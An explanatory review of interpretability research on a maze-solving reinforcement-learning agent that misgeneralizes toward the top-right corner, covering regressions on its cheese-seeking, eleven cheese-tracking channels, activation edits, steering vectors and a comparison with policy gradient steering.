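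Peli thinks the results favour shard theory, which describes an agent as a collection of learned influences that grow stronger or weaker depending on the situation. In training, the cheese was close to both the corner and the decision square, and the agent still tends to go for the cheese under those conditions. But the post also suggests a simpler possibility. The agent may get some value on every step from being near the corner and a constant value from being on the cheese's square, without knowing that reaching the cheese ends the game. Peli doubts that this model would predict the agent's choices well, but thinks it deserves a fair test.

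### Whether the corner effects are real

When the team first published its results on a forum, one reader wondered why the cheese's distance from the corner mattered so much, since convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere. Another reader guessed that this distance approximated nonlinear effects of other features in the regression. Alex Turner, who led the project, was confident that the relationship was not an artifact and pointed to two mazes. The mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner in one maze, but doesn't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner in the other. The second reader then clarified that the guess was about the decision square's distance from the corner region, not the cheese's.

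A co-author posting as monte m added heat maps of how often the agent found the cheese at different offsets from the corner. It always found the cheese inside the training region and generally found it less often farther away. The relationship was clear but not linear, and monte m noted that it was not direct evidence of causation. A convolutional network could still have such an effect, because the dense layers at its end can treat positions differently. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* also found that channels near the end of the network often indicate the way to the corner when the cheese is outside its training region.

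The team's first regression included a fourth feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5-by-5 corner region, which had a coefficient of +1.326. Other things being equal, the agent was more likely to get the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner. The team had expected the opposite and later decided that the positive coefficient was a statistical artifact.

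The team may have dismissed it too quickly. One reader pointed out that an agent should be less inclined to go to the corner when the corner is a long walk away, which makes the cheese the likelier choice. Another of Peli's results fits this explanation. Adding the number of steps from the cheese to the corner to the three-feature equation raised its accuracy to 84.1 percent, but the new coefficient was positive, +1.099, so Peli declined to interpret it. Because the mazes have no loops, the path from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square:

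steps from cheese to corner = steps from cheese to decision square + steps from decision square to corner

The equation accounts for the steps from the cheese to the decision square. With those held fixed, a longer path from the cheese to the corner means a longer walk from the decision square to the corner. The positive coefficient may therefore reflect the same effect as the +1.326 in the first regression. Correlations between the distances could still produce both results, but editing mazes to lengthen only the walk to the corner would test the effect directly.

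### Networks trained with other cheese regions

Langosco and colleagues found that agents reached randomly placed cheese more often when the training region was larger, but that the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues fitted their three-feature equation to 13 of these networks, from *n* = 3 to *n* = 15, with about 550 mazes for each. They left out *n* = 1 and *n* = 2 because those networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 squares. Those two networks can still reasonably be described as going to the corner.

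| Feature | Networks with a negative coefficient | Zero | Positive | Range of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, cheese to corner | 13 | 0 | 0 | −2.286 to −1.212 |
| Steps, decision square to cheese | 13 | 0 | 0 | −1.606 to −0.276 |
| Straight-line distance, decision square to cheese | 9 | 3 | 1 | −0.745 to 0.150 |

The zeros arise because the regression penalizes large coefficients and removes features that add little. The results support the first two features across all 13 networks and leave the third in doubt. The sizes of the coefficients are less reliable than their signs. In this smaller sample, the *n* = 5 network has a larger coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese than for steps, the reverse of the result in the main analysis.

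With *n* = 15, the cheese could appear anywhere in mazes of up to 15 by 15 squares, but Turner found a few recordings in which the agent did not go to it. A reader of Peli's post argued that slightly more varied training, such as also placing cheese in the bottom right, would produce an agent that nearly always found the cheese. Turner expected the mixed behaviour to persist under many small changes of this kind, but thought it might disappear if the cheese were scattered over 25 fixed squares throughout the maze.

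### Predictions made in advance

Before releasing the results, Turner posted *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* under the name TurnTrout. Turner described the training and asked people to predict what the agent would do with cheese elsewhere in the maze, which features of a maze would affect its behavior, and whether the network would have a single goal, several goals that depend on context, or something stranger.

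Most of the readers who gave a probability that the network has a single goal thought it unlikely. Three put it at 10 percent or less, while one put it at 80 percent. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several context-dependent goals, so the majority predicted well by the team's interpretation. But their predictions were not entirely independent of the team's views, because the post's title named shard theory, which favours that answer, and one reader had already talked to the team about the results.

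Predictions about particular distances were less accurate. One reader expected the straight-line distance to the cheese to matter rather than the distance through the maze, and suggested that the agent might go for any cheese within five squares and ignore cheese farther away. The evidence was stronger for distance through the maze, and Peli found that the effects of distance were fairly smooth, without a sharp threshold.

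Another reader predicted that, with other distances held fixed, the agent would get the cheese more often when the cheese was closer to the corner. The reader gave this a 90 percent probability for straight-line distance and 92 percent for the number of steps. The prediction was right for straight-line distance but wrong for steps, because the coefficient for steps to the corner became positive once the regression included the other distances. The reader also gave a probability of only about one third that a decision square close to the corner would make the agent more likely to get the cheese, and was right to doubt it.

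One reader was 75 percent confident that the agent would find cheese in the top left or bottom right of very large mazes less than a third of the time, but the team did not publish figures for those cases.

Before the project began, Turner had also predicted that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after accounting for path length. The first regression seemed to confirm this, and the team listed the effect among its main results. After the second batch of runs failed to reproduce it, Turner regretted giving it such prominence.

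## The channels that track the cheese, and redirecting the agent through them

To respond to its distance from the cheese, the maze agent needs some information about where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues looked for that information in the output of the first residual block of the second IMPALA block, after eight of the *n* = 5 network's 15 convolutional layers. The later layers receive only this output, which consists of 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, so any information about the cheese's position that affects the agent's moves must pass through it.

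### How the team picked eleven channels

The team built a maze editor and a viewer that redrew the activations after every change, so they could move the cheese without changing the walls and see which channels responded. Peli started with the channels whose activations differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it (the team called this difference the cheese vector) and noticed channel 55. Its activations are usually around 0.6 where the cheese is and around −0.2 elsewhere. If the cheese moves left, the patch of positive activations moves left too.

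Peli then set all of channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes. This reliably weakened the agent's tendency to go for the cheese, but only slightly, and Peli saw no other effect on its behaviour. Peli and Turner later looked through all 128 channels and found eleven that visibly track the cheese: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

Picking channels by eye works well for bright spots that move with the cheese. It can miss a channel that marks the cheese faintly, spreads the information over a wide area, or responds only in some parts of the maze. The eleven channels are therefore the obvious cases, and there may be others.

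Information about the cheese is fairly local at this depth. A cheese pixel in the top left corner of the screen can affect only 25 of a channel's 256 activations, and one in the middle can affect 100. If the mouse is on the far side of a large maze, the activations around it cannot yet depend on the cheese, so later layers have to combine information about the two.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used clustering algorithms to group similar positions in the same layer, treating each of the 256 positions as a point with 128 coordinates, one per channel. Clustering gave recognizable groups in the network's first layer, such as corners and straight stretches of path. In the layer with channel 55, one algorithm put most positions into a single group and left each of the others by itself. A second algorithm and sorting by hand did not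 produce clear concepts either. In an earlier layer, they found channels that marked the mouse but none that marked only the cheese.

These results are weak evidence against the eleven channels, because clustering can easily miss such a signal. Suppose the cheese raises each of the eleven channels by 0.8 at one position, roughly as it does in channel 55. This adds 11 × 0.8² ≈ 7 to the squared distance between that position and a similar one without cheese. If ordinary positions typically differ by 0.5 in each of the other 117 channels, those differences add 117 × 0.5² ≈ 29, so the cheese has little influence on the grouping. Moving the cheese in an otherwise unchanged maze avoids this problem, because the differences between walls and paths cancel out.

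### Swapping in activations from another maze

A channel can track the cheese without affecting the agent's moves, and it can also carry other information. Mini and colleagues therefore tested the strict hypothesis that the eleven channels depend only on the cheese's position and affect behaviour only by conveying that position.

They tested this by resampling. They ran the agent in maze A but replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from another maze, B, leaving the other 117 channels unchanged. Suppose B has different walls but has its cheese in the same place on the screen. If the hypothesis is right, the eleven channels have the same activations in both mazes, so the replacement should change nothing. If B's cheese is somewhere else, the copied activations indicate that place instead, and the agent should act more as if the cheese were there.

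The results in the team's example mazes mostly fit these predictions. Activations from a maze with cheese in the same place hardly affected the agent's route. When the activations came from a maze with cheese near the top right, the agent went to that position. But when they came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead.

The team then counted how often resampling changed the most probable action at the decision square across 200 mazes. Activations from mazes with cheese elsewhere changed it in 40 percent of cases, and activations from mazes with cheese in the same place changed it in 11 percent. This difference is far too large to be due to chance.

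The 40 percent would not have to be close to 100 even if the eleven channels were the agent's only source of information about the cheese, because both cheese positions may lie in the same direction from the decision square, and in some mazes the agent was going to the corner anyway. The 11 percent is more of a problem for the strict hypothesis, which predicts zero. Some of these changes may be slight, since a shift of two percentage points can change the most probable action when the top two have probabilities of 48 and 46 percent. Mini and colleagues concluded that the channels also weakly affect behaviour through something other than the cheese's position.

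In another test, the team placed the mouse on every open square of 30 mazes, instead of only the decision square, and measured the average change in the action probabilities. As a control, they also resampled eleven channels chosen at random from the other 117.

| Channels resampled | Average change, cheese in the same place (percent) | Average change, cheese in a random place (percent) |
|---|---|---|
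| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60 | 0.54 |

A different cheese position in the other maze adds 0.38 percentage points for the eleven cheese-tracking channels but makes little difference for the random channels. This supports the idea that the eleven channels convey the cheese's position to later layers more than typical channels do.

But the table contradicts the claim that these channels carry only the cheese's position. If they did, there would be no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. About 70 percent of the effect (0.88 of the 1.26 points) remains in that case, which is more than the effect for random channels.

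Turner found these results a little weaker than expected. Mini and colleagues suggest that they happened to pick channels with unusually large effects on the agent's actions. As evidence, they resampled channel 55 alone, which changed the action probabilities by 0.18 percent with the cheese in the same place and 0.31 percent with it elsewhere. For channel 52, which they had picked at random, both figures were 0.06 percent. This could explain why 0.88 is larger than 0.60, but not why it is larger than zero. If the channels depended only on the cheese's position, activations copied from a maze with the cheese in the same place would be identical to the originals, and copying them would change nothing, however strongly later layers respond to them.

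The channels may also respond to walls near the cheese or to the mouse. The team ran the network only once on the other maze and inserted those activations for every mouse position in the first maze. Any information about the mouse in the eleven channels would therefore have been wrong for most positions, which could explain some of the 0.88 percent.

The percentages in the table are small partly because they average over many squares where nothing important happens. In a maze with 100 open squares, a shift of 40 percentage points at the decision square and no change elsewhere would average to 0.4 percentage points, even though it could send the agent to a different destination. A reader of the team's post suggested giving more weight to the squares the agent visits most. The count at decision squares is a better guide to whether the channels affect the agent's destination, but Mini and colleagues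 did not report a random-channel control for it.

### Redirecting the agent with one activation

Resampling the eleven channels replaces 11 × 256 = 2,816 activations. Turner suspected that a much smaller edit, moving the positive patch in channel 55, might be enough to redirect the mouse. At every step, the team set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and let the network finish its computation as usual.

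To choose which activation to edit, they mapped the 16-by-16 activation grid onto the 25-by-25 maze grid. The ninth column of activations, for example, covers the strip from 12.5 to about 14.1 squares from the left edge, so the edit cannot target a single maze square precisely. Parallel corridors in a full-size maze can be only two squares apart, so the patch may overlap two corridors that are far apart by path.

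The agent often went to the chosen area and ignored the real cheese, even though the other ten cheese-tracking channels still marked the cheese's actual position. The conflicting positions could have left the agent unable to navigate if later layers had depended on the channels being consistent, for instance because they used the cheese's position to locate the top right.

The edit did not always work. In the maze the team used most, it worked reliably for targets in the top half but less reliably for those in the bottom half. The team had also tuned the value of 5.5 by hand on that maze, which partly explains the edit's success there. They then posted three randomly generated mazes without selecting for good results, and the edit had little effect in one of them. In some mazes, it did not change the agent's most probable route.

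A value of 5.5 is also about nine times what channel 55 normally reaches at the cheese, and later layers may respond to such a large value in ways they never would to real cheese. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a similar study, notes this problem with its own edits, most of which needed values far outside the normal range. Resampling helps here because it uses only activations from real mazes and can still redirect the agent.

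The team also tried setting all of channel 55 to −0.2, except for +5.6 at the target. This redirected the agent about as well as the single edit and slightly weakened the pull of the real cheese, presumably because it erased the channel's positive patch there. The exact pattern of negative values therefore seems to matter little. The next residual block begins by setting negative values to zero, but its residual connection can still carry the original values to the third IMPALA block, so they could have had an effect.

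Not all of the eleven channels have the same effect. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 seemed to work only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top right. An analysis with integrated gradients also suggested that later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently. In the comments on the post, the team proposed that each channel feeds a computation that encourages the agent to go for cheese under slightly different conditions, but they had not yet worked out what those computations are.

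### Measuring how well redirection works

To go beyond examples, Mini and colleagues needed a score that would be comparable for near and far targets. The probability that the agent walks straight to a target is the product of the probabilities of all the correct moves, so it shrinks with every extra step. They corrected for this by taking the geometric mean, which they call the normalized path probability:

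normalized path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps on the shortest path, and each p is the probability of the correct move at that step. The network has 15 outputs for the five actions, because Langosco and colleagues used the same design for several games. Three outputs move the mouse left, three move it right, one moves it up, one moves it down, and seven do nothing. The probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of the outputs that produce it.

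Suppose a target is three steps away and the correct moves have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability of making all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The normalized path probability is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. A path of any length would get the same score if every correct move had a probability of 0.71.

The team removed the cheese from each maze, aimed the edit at every open square in turn and scored the path from the start to that square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they set the corresponding activation to +1.0 in all eleven channels. They tuned the strength of both edits. The eleven-channel edit did better with a less extreme value, one much closer to what channel 55 normally reaches at the cheese.

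A score of 0.647 is an average probability per step, not the share of targets the agent reaches. If a target 12 steps away has this score, the agent has a 0.647¹² = 0.5 percent chance of walking there without a wrong move or pause. With a score of 0.695, the chance is 1.3 percent, so the difference between the two edits is larger than it looks. The agent reaches the target much more often than these percentages, because it can pause or step back and still get there.

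The score can also be high when the agent rarely reaches the target. For example, if 19 correct moves on a 20-step path each have a probability of 0.95 and the correct turn at a fork has a probability of 0.01, the score is still 0.76, even though the agent almost always takes the wrong branch. On another path with the same score, the agent might have a probability of 0.76 of moving correctly at every step and usually arrive after some wrong moves. Counting how often the agent reaches each target would distinguish these cases.

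Mini and colleagues show the unedited agent's scores as a heat map but do not give an average, so it is unclear how much of the 0.647 comes from the edit. Some of it certainly does not, because the unedited agent tends to head for the top right, and squares on or near that route score highly without the edit.

Two hypothetical cases give a rough idea of low scores. An agent that picked among the 15 outputs at random would move right with probability 3/15 and up with probability 1/15, so on a path with equal numbers of both moves it would score √(0.2 × 0.067) = 0.12. In the second case, the agent strongly favors moving to the corner, and the target lies ten steps along the route there and then ten steps down a side branch. If the correct moves have probabilities of 0.95 on the route and 0.05 on the branch, the score is 0.22. An agent that rarely enters side branches can therefore still have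 a fairly high average if many of the open squares lie on its usual route.

### Evidence that the team missed some cheese circuits

Mini and colleagues also tried redirecting the agent by putting real cheese on the target square, without editing the network. This gave higher scores than either edit, although they again show the result only as a heat map. They concluded that the network must have other mechanisms for seeking cheese besides the eleven channels.

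The random-channel control does not rule this out. A random set of eleven from the other 117 channels has only a 9 percent chance of including any particular one, so it could easily miss a few channels that also track the cheese. The information could also be spread so thinly over many channels that no single one stands out. Peli's experiment with channel 55 also suggests redundancy, because the agent still went for the cheese, though a little less strongly, when the whole channel was set to zero.

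However, even if the eleven channels contained all the information about the cheese, the edits might do worse than real cheese because they imitate its effects poorly. Real cheese can affect up to 100 activations in each channel, and the pattern differs between channels. Each edit sets only one activation per channel, uses the same value for all eleven, and may be slightly off target because each activation covers more than one square.

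A cleaner test would be to run the network on the same maze with cheese at the target, then copy only the eleven channels' activations into a run on the maze without cheese. Those channels would then match their activations for real cheese exactly. If the agent still went to the target less readily than it goes to real cheese, the missing information would have to be in the other 117 channels.

Editing more channels improved the scores. The team also tested a subset of seven channels that they considered effective, setting each to +2.3, and the scores fell between those for channel 55 alone and those for all eleven. This fits the idea that many channels contribute to cheese-seeking, although the strength of the edit changed along with the number of channels.

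### Why some places are hard to reach

The edits work best for targets near the path from the start to the top right corner. For the seven-channel edit, the average score was about 0.9 for squares on this path. It fell below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away, then levelled off at around 0.2. Larger mazes have more squares far from the path, which helps explain why the average score falls as mazes get bigger.

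Some of this decline comes from how the score is calculated. Suppose that, with the edit in place, correct moves have a probability of 0.95 on the path to the corner and 0.3 off it. A target that requires 20 steps on the path and 5 off it has a score of 0.75. With 20 steps off the path instead of 5, the score falls to 0.53, even though the edit works equally well at every step off the path. But this cannot explain scores below 0.3, which require the typical probability of correct moves off the path to be below 0.3 too.

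The unedited agent also has low scores for squares far from the path. To allow for this, the team divided the score with the edit by the score without it. The ratio was highest, at about 5, for targets fairly close to the path. It was lower for more distant targets but stayed above 1, so on average the edit made the agent more likely to head for the target at every distance.

One reason for the resistance is that the edit has to overcome the agent's tendency to go to the corner, which remained when the cheese was removed for these measurements. If the target is just off the usual path, the edit has to overcome this tendency at one fork and for a few steps afterwards, but if the target is deep in a side branch, it has to keep overcoming it as the agent moves farther from that path.

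Like real cheese, the edit is less likely to attract the agent when it is placed far from the corner or a long walk from the decision square. This is what one would expect if the edit feeds into the computations the network normally uses for cheese.

Training may have limited those computations to part of the screen. The game centres smaller mazes in the 25-by-25 grid, so cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 squares of a small maze appears near the middle of the screen, and in larger mazes it appears farther up and to the right. During training, the cheese was never more than about two squares below or to the left of the centre. The dense layers at the end of the network, which can treat positions differently, therefore never learned how to use signs of cheese in the bottom or left part of the screen.

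This explanation suggests that the top left and bottom right should be about equally hard to reach, since the start and the corner are placed symmetrically. But when a reader asked about the largest mazes, Turner guessed that editing about eleven activations would succeed half the time for the top left and 14 percent for the bottom right, though Turner had not run the experiment. If an experiment confirmed such a difference, something other than the cheese's positions in training would have to explain it.

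By the last convolutional layer, some channels signal a direction to move and no longer mark a place in the maze. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* reports that channel 73 acts as a signal to go right and channel 121 as a signal to go up. High activations in channel 121 appear only around the mouse, wherever the cheese is.

The post examined decision squares in large mazes where channel 73 was highly active. The cheese lay to the right in 98 percent of them when it was in its training region, but in only 33 percent when it was elsewhere. In the other 67 percent, the way to the corner led right. The mouse went right in 98 percent of cases in both settings. The post also found that high activation in channel 121 indicated the way to the cheese less often the farther the cheese was from the corner.

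The author hypothesizes that the final layers add up many such direction signals and the agent follows the direction with the most support. If so, an edit to channel 55 has to change enough of these signals to outweigh those that favour the corner. That would be harder for distant targets, where even real cheese often fails to make the signals point towards it. Nobody has yet traced how activity in channel 55 reaches channels 73 and 121, so this link between the two layers is a guess.

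## Steering vectors for the cheese and for the corner

Mini and colleagues had already tried a method that, unlike editing channel 55, doesn't require finding a particular channel first. They ran the network on two images that differ in one respect, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and used the difference, called a steering vector, to change the activations at later steps. They made one vector for the cheese and one for the top-right corner, both in the layer that contains the eleven cheese-tracking channels. They chose this layer by trying the cheese vector at every available layer and keeping the one that gave interesting results.

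### The cheese vector

To compute the cheese vector, the team put the mouse on its starting square and ran the network on the maze with and without the cheese:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

The vector has one number for each activation in the layer. At every later step in that maze, the team replaced the activations with

new activations = activations + α × cheese vector

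and let the network finish its computation. Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector, and setting it to +1 adds it. The team tried other values, but these worked best.

Suppose the layer had only two activations, with values (0.6, 0.3) when the cheese is present and (−0.2, 0.3) when it is not. The cheese vector is the difference, (0.8, 0). If the mouse moves and the activations become (0.6, 0.5), subtracting the vector gives (−0.2, 0.5) and adding it gives (1.4, 0.5).

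While the mouse is on its starting square, subtracting the cheese vector gives exactly the activations for the maze without cheese, so it has to work there. The team pointed out that this no longer holds once the mouse moves, because the activations change and the vector doesn't. But the error may often be small, because each activation at this depth depends on only part of the screen. If that part includes the cheese but neither the starting square nor the mouse's current square, the activation has the same value as when the team computed the vector, and subtraction still cancels the cheese's effect on it exactly. This helps explain why one fixed vector can work throughout a maze.

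The team tested the vector on 100 mazes by measuring how subtracting it changed the probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square. The median probability fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of moving towards the corner rose substantially, while the probability of other actions hardly changed. The probability of moving towards the cheese rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005.

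Any large enough disturbance might stop the agent from reaching the cheese, so the team tried adding random numbers of about the same size as the vector's entries. This made the agent's moves incoherent, whereas an agent with the cheese vector subtracted still navigates competently towards the top right.

Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. This surprised the team, who had first thought the vector might represent a general motivation to seek cheese. One possible reason is that the probability was already high. In half of the mazes it was at least 0.81, so it could rise by at most 0.19. But it had more room to rise in the other mazes, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

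### Using the cheese vector in other mazes

A cheese vector from one maze also works in another if the cheese is in nearly the same place on the screen. When Mini and colleagues subtracted one maze's vector in a second maze with different walls and colours but the same cheese position, the agent ignored the cheese there too. The vector had no effect in a third maze, where the cheese was elsewhere. From examples like these, they estimate that the cheese has to be within about two squares of its original position for the vector to work.

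This limit is consistent with the layer's resolution. Each activation corresponds to about 1.6 maze squares, so moving the cheese by two squares shifts its pattern by little more than one activation, and the old and new patterns still overlap. With a larger shift, subtracting the vector lowers activations where there is no cheese and leaves the real cheese's pattern intact.

Before looking at the other 14 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, Turner predicted with 80 percent confidence that subtracting a cheese vector would clearly work on at least 7 of them. It worked on all the networks that make detours for cheese, judging by maps of their preferred moves. The network with *n* = 1 never makes such detours, and the one with *n* = 2 makes them too rarely for a clear result. With *n* = 14, the edited agent weakly avoided the cheese instead of ignoring it, and Turner suggested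 that a smaller coefficient might work better for that network.

### The top-right vector

The corner is harder to isolate because nobody can remove it from the image. Peli had noticed, however, that the agent is more strongly drawn to the top right when the maze has an open path to the extreme corner of the grid. Turner therefore edited a maze to add such a path and left everything else unchanged, including the cheese. With the mouse on its starting square in both versions,

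top-right vector = activations with the path − activations for the original maze

(The formula in the paper's main text reverses the subtraction, but the appendix and Turner's post both give this order, which also fits the results.) The path has to connect to the rest of the maze. In Turner's experience, a single open square in the corner, cut off by walls, is not enough.

In the maze the team used most, the unedited mouse settled well below the top-right corner, but adding the top-right vector made it go all the way up. Across the same 100 mazes, adding the vector raised the probability of moving towards the corner at the decision square, but subtracting it did not lower that probability.

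In the same maze, the edit had minor effects at a coefficient of 0.5 and a strong effect at 1. Raising the coefficient to 5 or 10 changed little more, but at 20 the mouse tended to move down or left. The vector usually had less effect in small mazes, and in one of them it had none.

Top-right vectors often transfer between mazes. This puzzled Turner, because one would expect them to depend on the walls of the original maze. A vector from the team's usual maze sent the agent to the corner in a second maze. In a third, it seemed to make the agent go up and then right, without quite reaching the corner. A vector from a very small maze drew the agent towards the centre when added in a much larger one.

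This last case suggests that the vector marks a place on the screen. The game centres small mazes, so the top right of a very small one is near the middle of the screen. A vector that only strengthened the agent's tendency to go to the top right should not have sent it to the centre of a large maze. If the vector marks a place, it may transfer for the same reason as the cheese vector. Unlike the cheese, the corner is in the same place on the screen in all mazes of the same size.

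### Why each vector works in only one direction

The cheese vector works mainly when subtracted and the corner vector mainly when added, possibly because of how the team constructed them. Each vector is the activations for an image with an extra item (the cheese or a path to the corner) minus the activations for the image without it. An ordinary maze contains the cheese but usually has no path to the extreme corner, so subtracting the first vector may remove the cheese from the activations, while adding the second may introduce the missing path.

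| Vector | Start | Result of subtracting | Result of adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | A | B, as if the cheese were gone: much less cheese-seeking | 2A − B: no effect |
| Top-right | B | 2B − A: no effect | A, as if there were a path: more corner-seeking |

These results are exact when the mouse is on its starting square and approximate elsewhere. For both vectors, the edit that works moves the network's activations towards those produced by a real image on which the agent is known to behave differently. The edit that fails moves them in the opposite direction, where there may be no corresponding image.

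If this is right, the asymmetries depend on the starting maze as well as on the vector. Adding the cheese vector to the maze without cheese should attract the agent, and will have the same effect as real cheese while the agent is on its starting square. Similarly, subtracting the top-right vector in the edited maze should undo the effect of the path. This fits the earlier experiments with channel 55, in which raising an activation often attracted the agent to a place without cheese.

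The construction does not explain why going beyond A or B has so little effect. Peli suggested that the cheese vector affects whether the network detects cheese at one place. The network already detects the cheese, so a stronger signal would add nothing. A reader of Turner's post similarly proposed that adding the corner vector creates the illusion of a path, while subtracting it removes signs of a path that was not there anyway.

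Another reader doubted the explanation for the corner. The reader argued that if the network uses the path to compute how attractive the top right is, and the vector contains some of that result, then subtracting the vector should make the top right less attractive even in a maze without a path. The reader suggested trying later layers, where such a result seems more likely to appear, but Turner recalled that the cheese vector had worked well only in the layer the researchers used.

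A third reader pointed out that the network replaces negative numbers with zero between layers. Suppose an activation is −0.2 without a path and 0.6 with one. Adding the vector's 0.8 to −0.2 gives 0.6, which the next step leaves unchanged. Subtracting it gives −1.0, which becomes zero, just as −0.2 would have. This could explain the result for the corner, although the residual connection also carries the negative values forward. It explains the result for the cheese less well, because adding 0.8 to an activation of 0.6 gives 1.4, which the next step also leaves unchanged. Some later computation would have to level off to produce that result.

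Turner found an exception to this asymmetry on the network with *n* = 6, where adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking in one maze, even though subtracting it affected the two networks in very similar ways. Whatever limits the effect of a stronger cheese signal may therefore vary from network to network. One reader proposed measuring how the next few layers respond as α changes gradually, to find where the response levels off, but nobody has reported doing this.

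### Using both vectors at once

Mini and colleagues also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same run. The agent then ignored the cheese and was more strongly attracted to the corner, as if each edit had its usual effect. The researchers had expected the two edits to interfere.

The lack of interference is less surprising if both vectors correspond to locations on the screen. When the cheese is far from the corner, the vectors mostly change different activations. At the decision square, both edits also favour moving away from the cheese and towards the corner, so they are unlikely to conflict.

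Turner describes the combined effects as roughly additive. A reader suggested checking this by comparing the change in the network's output from both edits with the sum of the changes from each:

change from both = change from cheese edit alone + change from corner edit alone

The published examples show both effects in the combined run, but not how closely the two sides of this equation match.

### What the top-right vector reveals about the corner goal

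Eleven channels track the cheese, but nobody has identified any that track the corner. The main evidence of a corner goal halfway through the network is therefore a steering vector that works in only one direction.

Mini and colleagues hypothesize that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. One reader suggested instead that the vector changes what the network perceives without changing its goals. In the reader's deliberately simplified example, an agent values being far up and far right and also values finding cheese. If the vector makes it seem that there is a path to the extreme corner, the best reachable square seems farther up and to the right, so going there becomes more attractive even though the agent's values are the same.

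The second interpretation fits the vector's construction more directly, because the two images differ only in whether there is a path. It also explains why a vector from a small maze can send the agent to the centre of a large one. But the two interpretations are partly compatible, since detecting a path could also cause the network to raise the corner's priority. Comparing the vector's effects on channels that respond to open squares with its effects on other channels might help distinguish them.

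### A case in which subtraction fails

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) show in *Policy Gradient Steering* that vectors made by subtraction can miss what controls a choice. They trained a small network to walk from a start square to a goal in a grid with an upper and a lower route. The training favoured neither route. They then tried to make the agent prefer one route by changing its activations.

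They tested contrastive activation addition, which takes the average activations over all steps of successful runs along one route, subtracts the average for the other route, and adds the difference to the agent's activations as it plays. They also tested two more elaborate methods that compare the same runs: K-Steer, which trains a classifier to recognize the two routes from the activations, and COAST, which amplifies patterns typical of one route. As a baseline, they added random vectors. They chose the strength of each edit on separate validation runs.

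| Method | Upper route when steering up (percent) | Lower route when steering down (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43 | 57 |
| Random vector | 45 | 57 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 41 | 52 |
| COAST | 49 | 51 |
| K-Steer | 45 | 56 |
| Policy gradient steering | 82 | 83 |
| Retraining the weights | 86 | 92 |

None of the three contrastive methods did clearly better than a random vector. Contrastive activation addition made the desired route slightly less likely in both directions, though by no more than the usual variation between repetitions.

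The failure comes from the fork, the square where the routes divide. The network has no memory, so its activations there are the same whether the agent is about to go up or down, and their difference is zero. Any difference between the averages comes from squares the agent visits after choosing. Suppose the activations are (1, 2) at the fork, (3, 0) on the upper route and (0, 3) on the lower one. Averaging each route with the fork gives (2, 1) and (0.5, 2.5), so the vector is (1.5, −1.5). It reflects where the agent went, and adding it at the fork won't necessarily make the agent go there.

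Policy gradient steering, the method that Poupart and colleagues propose, asks how a small change in the activations would affect the probability of each action the agent took. It weights these gradients by how desirable the outcome was and averages them into one vector. If the agent has two possible actions at the fork, and each action's score is a weighted sum of the activations, then giving one upward run a reward of +1 and one downward run a reward of −1 yields

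vector = ½ × (weights for "up" − weights for "down")

This vector is not zero even though the activations are identical, because the two actions depend on them differently. In the experiment, the method edited both of the network's hidden layers, while the contrastive methods edited only the second. The extra layer does not explain the method's advantage, because the agent still took the upper route 81 percent of the time when the method edited only the second layer.

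The maze agent has no memory, so a vector made by comparing runs to the cheese with runs to the corner in the same maze would fail at the decision square. The cheese vector avoids this problem because its two images differ before the mouse makes any choice.

Subtraction has a related limitation for the corner. If the agent's weights give it an equally strong tendency to go to the top right in every maze, that tendency contributes equally to both sets of activations and cancels out. The top-right vector can capture only what changes when a path to the extreme corner appears. The agent also heads for the top right in mazes without such a path, and whatever produces that behaviour could be entirely missing from the vector.

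## Whether the cheese channels hold a goal or only a location

Mini and colleagues call the eleven cheese-tracking channels "goal representations" and write that their edits steer the network through its "internal motivational API", meaning internal controls over what the agent pursues. A reader of the team's post objected that moving the cheese should change the agent's belief about where the cheese is, but not its desire for cheese. Channel 55 might therefore encode only a location.

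Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for the part of the network's computation that draws the agent to a place, which tracks the cheese's location when there is cheese. A location signal is part of that computation, so editing the signal edits the motivation. Turner added that every motivation must be made of simple operations, none of which looks like a motivation by itself.

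That definition is very broad. It also covers the first-layer filters that respond to the cheese's pixels, because they belong to the same circuit, and few people would call those filters a goal.

The reader agreed that motivations reduce to simple operations but thought the distinction still mattered for control. In a maze, the agent goes somewhere else if you change where it "believes" the cheese is. A more capable agent with complicated plans might react unpredictably to a false belief, whereas editing its values should reliably change the kind of thing it does. Turner accepted this but was more interested in how learned motivations are built than in using them to control agents.

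### What each reading predicts

A "goal" in these channels could be either the destination the agent has chosen or the strength of its interest in cheese. The table compares both possibilities with the view that the channels hold only the cheese's location.

| Test | Channels hold the cheese's location | Channels hold the chosen destination | Channels hold the strength of interest in cheese | Result |
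|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an activation at an empty place | Agent goes there if it would go to real cheese there | Agent goes there wherever it is | Agent pursues the real cheese more | Agent often goes there, mostly near its usual route |
| Subtract the cheese vector | Agent acts as if the cheese were hidden | Agent has no destination | Agent ignores cheese, and the vector works in any maze | Agent goes to the corner; the vector works only for cheese in nearly the same place |
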